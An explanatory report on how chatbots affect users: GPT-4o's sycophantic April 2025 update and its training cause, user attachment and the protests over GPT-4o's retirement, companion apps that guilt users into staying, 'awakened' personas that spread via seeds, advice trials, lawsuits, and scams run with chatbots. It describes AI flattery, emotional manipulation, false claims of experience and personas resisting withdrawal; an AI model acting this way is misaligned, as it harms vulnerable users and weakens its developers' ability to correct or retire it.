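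Both companies sell the chatbots they study, decide what counts as a problem and control the data that outsiders would need to check the results. Anthropic did publish findings that reflect badly on Claude, and Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots. But few researchers outside the companies have enough conversations to run a study of similar size.

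### Small shares of very large numbers

OpenAI calls conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare." Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opened with the "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Both descriptions use the same estimates, and both can be true because 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

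Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three groups to get nearly three million people, which is too high because OpenAI says the groups overlap. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million.

Anthropic says that severe potential for reality distortion is very rare, but that even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this severe potential. This assumes that its users discuss the same mix of topics as Claude's and that it responds in the same way.

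OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known rates measure different things and are close only by coincidence. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which Claude could seriously distort someone's beliefs.

A low rate matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but the number of people it represents matters more to a health service or regulator. Neither figure shows how many of those people would have been well without the chatbot. OpenAI could partly answer this by giving a random half of a large group of users a less sycophantic ChatGPT and comparing how many in each half later showed signs of psychosis or mania. If 0.07% did so with the ordinary version, detecting a one-tenth reduction would take about two million users in each half, and ChatGPT has several hundred times that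 many.

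## Attachment to GPT-4o and other companion chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT on a small group of users. It checked whether they liked the new version, which they did, but not whether it was good for them. OpenAI released the new version to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. It later needed two attempts to retire the underlying model, GPT-4o, because some users had grown attached to it.

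GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people used it as a companion chatbot, for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. They used chatbots like ChatGPT for this far more often than apps designed for companionship.

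### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

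In a hypothetical example, an honest but unwelcome answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training favours flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to trial users' positive reactions than to these doubts, and finished releasing the update on April 25. It found that the model flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

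OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the update's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, and reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Rolling back the update did not remove the warmth that people already liked in GPT-4o.

### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return. Paying subscribers got it back.

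Users didn't always get the model they had selected, though. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models had a better personality and more options for customising it, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company was facing eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI officials had privately found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

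Entrepreneur reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions of the model. They could do this because OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, but Wu notes that four days later it removed the version closest to ChatGPT's and left only older ones.

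How many people lost a companion is unclear, partly because OpenAI didn't specify what the 0.1% was a share of. If it was a share of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, about 900,000 were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, but the number was smaller if it was a share of daily users. The share was presumably much higher among paying subscribers, the only people OpenAI had restored the model for. Some people who chose GPT-4o may have preferred it for writing or other work without feeling attached to it.

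*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that protesters wrote on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their companion and thought it could not exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others grieved that they hadn't been able to say goodbye.

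Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. These are percentages of posts, and the 6,270 accounts in the study averaged almost ten posts each, so the most active protesters count the most. Lai cautions that people who post in public may exaggerate their grief for effect.

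### How attachment forms

People usually become close by spending time together and gradually telling each other private things. A chatbot makes this unusually easy because it is available at any hour, replies warmly, may remember what the user said last week, and doesn't have to leave for work or family. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, experienced it as intimate, understanding and always present.

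Self-disclosure seems to be important to attachment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants expressed dependence on a chatbot after they told it about their problems and received support. One felt sad about "venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. Such a person may have become attached because they were lonely, so finding lonely people among heavy users doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

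Chatbots' lack of demands on their users doesn't explain every attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs and that they had to look after it.

Some companion apps also pressure people who try to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major apps responded to a goodbye with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or afraid of missing out, and these tactics increased engagement. They fit the definition of manipulation much better than warmth alone does, because they exploit the user's sense of obligation to keep them talking.

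### Two month-long trials

In a four-week trial before the April update, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each using text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the personality of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted it at different strengths to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and took a personal interest in the user. The 2,028 participants chatted with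 the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could use their earlier chats. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had only one conversation.

Some of the best-known findings from these trials are correlations, because the researchers did not randomise everything they compared.

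| Comparison | Trial | Randomised? | Result for the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Fang and colleagues | Yes | Slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence |
| More or less daily use | Fang and colleagues | No | More loneliness and dependence, less time with people |
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Sadness when conversations ended 6.0 points higher; interest in future AI companionship 5.8 points higher |
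| Emotional or political topics | Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Reliance on the AI 8.6 points higher; emotional health very slightly worse |
| Access to earlier chats or none | Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Mostly no effect |
| A month of conversations or only one | Kirk and colleagues | No | Twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI |

Kirk's points are on scales from 0 to 100. The differences between Fang's randomised groups were tiny. For example, the voice groups scored about 0.1 lower than the text group on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. This comparison is also less reliable because the researchers adjusted for the time people spent with ChatGPT, which the voices had increased.

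The correlation with heavy use remained after Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely, sociable or dependent people had been near the start, but it could still arise without any effect of the chatbot. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk with ChatGPT more. Even the heaviest use in the study was far below Allan Brooks's average of about 14 hours a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

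Kirk's trial gives better evidence that a chatbot's personality can cause attachment. It also shows that people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

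Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, on a scale where 1 was the warmest, and the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

Letting the model use participants' earlier chats had little effect on attachment, though participants clearly noticed when it could. They also thought warm models without this access knew them better than cold ones did. A month of short conversations may have been too little time to build a shared history, whereas GPT-4o's users had more than a year.

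The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they sorted everyone into one of four groups, however small the changes. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, one more showed the pattern than would have if they had discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model.

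The trials appear to disagree about personal conversations. In Fang's trial, people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent at the end than those who could talk about anything, whereas Kirk found that emotional topics increased reliance. This may be because the trials measured different things. Fang's scale covered distress and needing the chatbot, while Kirk's included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, which people are more likely to do if they have been telling it about their problems. The comparison groups also differed, since the one in Fang's trial could choose personal topics too.

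### Relief and dependence

Some users say that GPT-4o helped them through depression, and some of them may well be right. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. Loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks of Fang's trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

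Kirk and colleagues measured mood before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking models improved it by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, although this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking models had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. So a person could truthfully report feeling better after every conversation without being any better off after a month.

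A chatbot can also bring relief to someone who is dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents," who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Asking these users only whether the chatbot helps them would miss the problematic use.

Dependence is not inevitable, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Without a comparison like this, researchers might mistake the ordinary appeal of a daily routine for something peculiar to chatbots. But an assigned companion is unlikely to mean as much to someone as one they chose.

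Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service where people talk with fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who reported more intensive chatbot use in the first survey were more likely to report using chatbots for companionship and confiding in them in the second. Those who were more engaged at the time of the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

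Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But the effects were very small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. The results would look much the same if people who had lost friends during the year turned to chatbots for company. The study makes it less likely that companions greatly improve the lives of their most committed users. It doesn't show that everyone who tries one will end up worse off, because use at the start did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for use at the end.

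### Attachment as a form of influence

People can be fond of a chatbot without believing what it says, and none of these trials tested whether attached users are easier to persuade. Attachment could still increase a chatbot's total influence by bringing people back for more conversations.

Kirk and colleagues also found that people who used a relationship-seeking model for a month believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, though nobody had argued for this. Their belief was 4.9 points higher than that of people who used a relationship-avoiding model. The difference is slightly larger than the shift of nearly 4 points in the experiment on US presidential candidates, where chatbots openly tried to persuade people. Part of it could come from the relationship-avoiding models making AI seem less conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later, which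 suggests that repetition mattered. The relationship-seeking models had also claimed experiences they never had, so some of this influence was deceptive even though the conversations weren't about AI.

The protests are evidence that a model can also influence the company that runs it, through users who are attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A company that discovers a fault in a popular model would then have to withdraw it against the wishes of the people most exposed to that fault. This can happen without the model planning it, because training on user approval makes the model warm, and some people become attached to it and object when it is withdrawn.

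The first withdrawal fits this account well. OpenAI reversed it within days and says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The protesters therefore affected models used by hundreds of millions of people outside the campaign.

But customers also protest when a company discontinues a favourite product that isn't a chatbot. Lai found that complaints about losing the choice of model tended to appear with demands for users' rights, but not noticeably with expressions of grief. OpenAI had removed the model without warning in August, which would have annoyed even people who used it only for work. The protest around the final retirement was larger, at least on X, but it failed. By then OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, had newer models that most users preferred, and was defending itself in court. Users' attachment made GPT-4o harder to retire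 but evidently didn't enable them to prevent it.

### Personas that users spread

A stronger claim is that some chatbots have persuaded users to campaign for them. Adele Lopez made it in September 2025 in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong based on her search through hundreds of Reddit accounts or more. She describes a recurring sequence:

1. A user reports that ChatGPT, nearly always GPT-4o, has "awakened" as a persona with a name and an inner life.
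2. The user introduces the persona on Reddit, often with a long manifesto that it wrote, and may come to see it as a friend or lover.
3. The two begin a project, such as campaigning for AI rights or promoting a mystical philosophy about spirals.
4. The user posts "seeds," prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores," files that let a particular persona continue on another model.

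Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the kind of persona she was studying. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Because this was several weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, she suspects that an earlier update, in late March, caused the increase. Most of these users were not psychotic, but she thinks most of the personas were harmful because they reinforced false beliefs. She calls the personas parasites, but notes that a parasite doesn't need to have intentions.

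One commenter objected that the essay barely discusses what the users believe. The commenter argued that if users think a sentient being is in trouble, they are choosing to post its messages out of misguided altruism, unlike the host of a parasite, and compared the essay to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians think it is true. Another reader found it useful to set the users' beliefs aside, because claims of sentience can help a persona spread whether or not they are true. The first commenter replied that this still doesn't explain why people choose to pass on this text and ignore most others.

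Lopez answered that a user's good motives don't make a persona harmless, and that users also act out of a sense of importance that the AI has encouraged. She conceded that some cases are just an odd kind of friendship. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* distinguishes what a persona intends from how well the pattern spreads. On this view, prompts that get people to share them will become common even if every persona is only imitating science fiction.

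The evidence doesn't establish whether the chatbot or the user is leading. Lopez mostly saw public posts, and in the few transcripts she found, the user had often begun with a seed from someone else. The chatbot was then giving the user the awakened AI they were looking for. Showing that the chatbot proposed the campaign would require complete conversations that began with something ordinary, as Brooks's did. Her search also can't show how common these personas are, because she looked for accounts that fitted the pattern.

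If Lopez is right, users persuaded in these private conversations then post publicly. The posts don't seem to spread widely. Moderators of ordinary forums removed them quickly, and many users retreated to their own forums, where the personas largely wrote to one another. Activity fell noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although Lopez still found new cases.

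## People who acted on a chatbot's advice

Far more people ask chatbots for advice than campaign on their behalf. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask about personal matters. If 20% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users did so, that would be 240 million people. In July 2025 the researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial to test how many people act on such advice and whether it helps them.

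### A trial of personal advice

The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific, in a sample that roughly matched the census. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group, about one in nine, talked with it about a hobby or interest instead. The researchers used the May 2024 version of the model, not the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had been told to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 95% of them reported whether they had followed that advice.

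| Group | Share who said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Discussed a personal problem | 75.6% |
| Discussed a problem with a chatbot that had their personal details | 77.7% |
| Discussed a problem with a chatbot that lacked those details | 73.6% |
| Discussed a hobby or interest | 59.5% |

The hobby group could follow advice too, because GPT-4o made suggestions whatever the topic. The researchers also varied whether its instructions emphasised safety and whether they included a request for specific, practical steps. Neither change reliably affected how many people followed the advice.

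A language model rated the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People were not reliably less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher by these measures, and more than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, but 62% of those with the most severe problems also said they had.

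The finding about stakes is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated relationship was slightly negative and the data are compatible with people following advice modestly less often as the stakes rise. Most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so few cases were at the top of the scale. A participant might also have followed a different suggestion from the one the model rated. For example, someone told to consider leaving a job and to update their CV could update only the CV and truthfully report following the advice.

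The advice did not make people measurably better off than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement, but so did people who had followed suggestions about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act and to feel better. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

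### What people's own reports can show

Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said. Some may have misremembered, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Random assignment should have put about as many forgetful or agreeable people in the hobby group as in the other group, so their answers could inflate both percentages but would not easily explain the 16-point gap. The difference in topic might explain it, since someone with a painful back has more reason to act within three weeks than someone who has heard about a new board game.

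Self-report also doesn't show how much the advice changed people's behavior. Suppose 100 people ask how to sleep better, the chatbot suggests going to bed earlier, and 75 later say they did. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, the advice changed what 25 people did. The researchers can't use the hobby group to estimate how many people would have acted without the advice, because its members talked about something else. They would have needed a group who described the same kinds of problem, received no advice and later said what they had done. Job applications or pharmacy records could confirm some of the answers.

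### Requested advice and attempted persuasion

Someone who asks for advice wants help and expects to do something about a problem. Unlike in the political experiments, the chatbot often has no opposing view to overcome. A person who can't decide whether to confront a colleague may need only one plausible suggestion to act, and a survey of attitudes might show almost no change because the person had no firm opinion before.

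The 75.6% therefore suggests that a chatbot can affect what people do without being especially persuasive, not that GPT-4o is more persuasive than the chatbots that moved political attitudes by about 10 points. Claude's effect on donations was undetectable months later, but resigning on a chatbot's advice can affect someone even after they have forgotten the conversation.

Earlier research found that people often reject advice that conflicts with their opinions or comes from a machine. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of such resistance, but they had no human advisers for comparison, so participants might have followed a friend's advice even more often. But *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

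In their own study, they asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it had personal information about them. Asking an AI for advice could also affect their stated willingness to ask other people.

### When the advice is good

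Following a chatbot's advice is often sensible. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI replies with the most popular Reddit replies to people seeking advice about their well-being. They ranked the AI replies higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so users who missed GPT-4o may have had reasons other than attachment.

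People also often ask chatbots about money. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that are optimal in standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income, and it reflected biases in what users told the chatbot.

Relying on the user's account is a particular problem in personal disputes, where the chatbot gets only one side. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that, in the sycophancy research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, chatbots tended to go along with users even when users described harmful or illegal behaviour. A user who leaves out their own part in an argument may get confident advice based on an incomplete account.

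Clearly dangerous advice was rare in the British trial. A second AI model checked GPT-4o's replies and replaced those it considered harmful before participants saw them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one of these replies.

The filter may have missed some bad advice. Clinicians, career coaches and counsellors rated the examples used to train it, but they often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, and the researchers dropped the most disputed examples. The filter was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from clearly harmful advice, but that test left out advice rated between the two.

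A chatbot that gives bad advice by mistake can injure someone without manipulating them. Advice can also lead people away from what they want without being false, as in the "action distortion" that Sharma and colleagues looked for in Claude conversations.

### Lawsuits over deaths and other harms

The trial tested one short, filtered conversation in the general population, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis or about months of use. Much of the evidence on those situations is now in lawsuits.

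Two lawsuits concern medical advice from ChatGPT. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The parents say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

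Many other suits allege that the chatbot did more than answer a question. A California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a suit by Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks believing he had broken encryption.

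The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to take his own life.

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children.

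The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users into spending more time with ChatGPT and depending on it. Failing to discourage someone is an omission rather than manipulation. When a person asks for advice, a chatbot can do harm without manipulating them, simply by helping with what they have already decided to do.

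Oregon followed in November with a $2 billion suit alleging that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system could be perfect. It also called for industry-wide policies. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

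Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the events alleged in October may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

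### What courts have decided

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a lawsuit against OpenAI continue on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI sought dismissal because the family had also sued in state court. Seeborg rejected that argument, which did not concern whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, so the ruling is not a finding of harm.

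The order to coordinate the California cases was also procedural. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, reports that the court found common questions of law and fact and sent the cases to a single court in San Francisco. Coordination makes the cases easier to manage but has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in those cases as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

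If OpenAI settles with the states, it might change ChatGPT and pay compensation without any court deciding what the chatbot did to particular users. The states brought similar claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, and those claims ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement.

### Full transcripts without a comparison

Courts can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see. A woman who said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her sued OpenAI, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within about a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, had to rely on users who volunteered their logs.

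A complaint quotes the passages that help the plaintiff, but the full log can show who first raised a dangerous idea, whether the user asked for advice or got it unprompted, how often the chatbot urged the user to get help, and whether its answers changed over weeks. The log is far more informative than a yes or no in a survey, although courts may keep the most private records sealed.

Even a complete transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, so a single case can be misleading. In the British trial, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires between the conversation and the follow-up. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies. Someone who read only the transcript of a person who got worse after discussing a failing marriage might easily blame the advice.

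Detailed evidence can still make one explanation much more likely than another. If someone had taken a medicine reliably for years, asked ChatGPT how to stop, followed its schedule exactly and then fell ill, the sequence would be strong evidence that the advice contributed. The chatbot's part in a suicide after months of depression is harder to judge, because the depression alone could have led to the death.

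Juries in the private suits would have to decide what probably caused one person's harm. A verdict against OpenAI would be evidence that such harm can happen, which the averages in the trial don't rule out. It wouldn't show how common the harm is, since people don't sue over advice that helped them and many who are harmed never sue. The state suits may provide even less evidence about causes, because their main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. A state might be able to prove that without showing how often ChatGPT's advice hurt people.

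## Scammers and covert operators who use private conversation

Scammers use private conversation to harm people on purpose. They did so by letter, telephone and email long before chatbots existed, and they now use chatbots to write, translate and sometimes conduct the conversations.

### From an advertisement to the last payment

In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam it called "Date Bait," which very likely operated from Cambodia. It offered Indonesian men a dating and escort service that didn't exist. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer who had connected its models to the scammers' own software. Some users told ChatGPT that they worked in scams, and one gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The scam had five steps:

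1. The scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for "Klub Romantis" and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent the man to the messaging app Telegram.
3. On Telegram, a mixture of human workers and automated replies continued the conversation in increasingly sexual language. They invited him to a fake dating platform, where AI-written announcements congratulated invented clients on winning prizes.
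4. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete a series of "missions." Each required a larger payment, for example for a VIP card or a hotel deposit.
5. The scammers invented a fee to extract one last large payment, which they called the "kill." When he had sent as much as he could, they blocked him.

One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time.

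ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that estimated how much each victim could still pay. The scammers' inputs suggest they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and workers reporting to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate.

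Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much AI contributed to the scammers' earnings. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged. The scammers therefore used broadcast advertising to find people and one-on-one conversations to take their money.

### A week with a human or an AI partner

Human workers still did much of the talking in Date Bait. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do it alone. The paper studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a romance or friendship over weeks before steering the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

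The researchers first interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such scams, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, largely by following scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

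In the experiment, 22 people texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a software agent based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the participants thought that both were human and that the study was about online relationships. Both partners followed a plan adapted from scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

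Participants trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner.

Those percentages represent about ten and four of the 22 participants. If the partners had been equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

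Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, and most participants came from a university community. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. Installing a free app is much easier than handing over savings. The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a friend for a week and that some people will then do it a small favour. It is too small to establish that AI is better at this than people, and it can't show how many people would lose money.

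After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since several participants had suspected the AI earlier and then accepted its excuses. One had asked the AI whether it was using AI to reply and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects.

### A cloned activist and a search for informants

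Covert political operators can skip building trust with a target by impersonating someone the target already knows. In one of the nine influence operations Anthropic described, operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used a clone of his account to hold live political conversations with his contacts in Iran, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved.

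Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political wing. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

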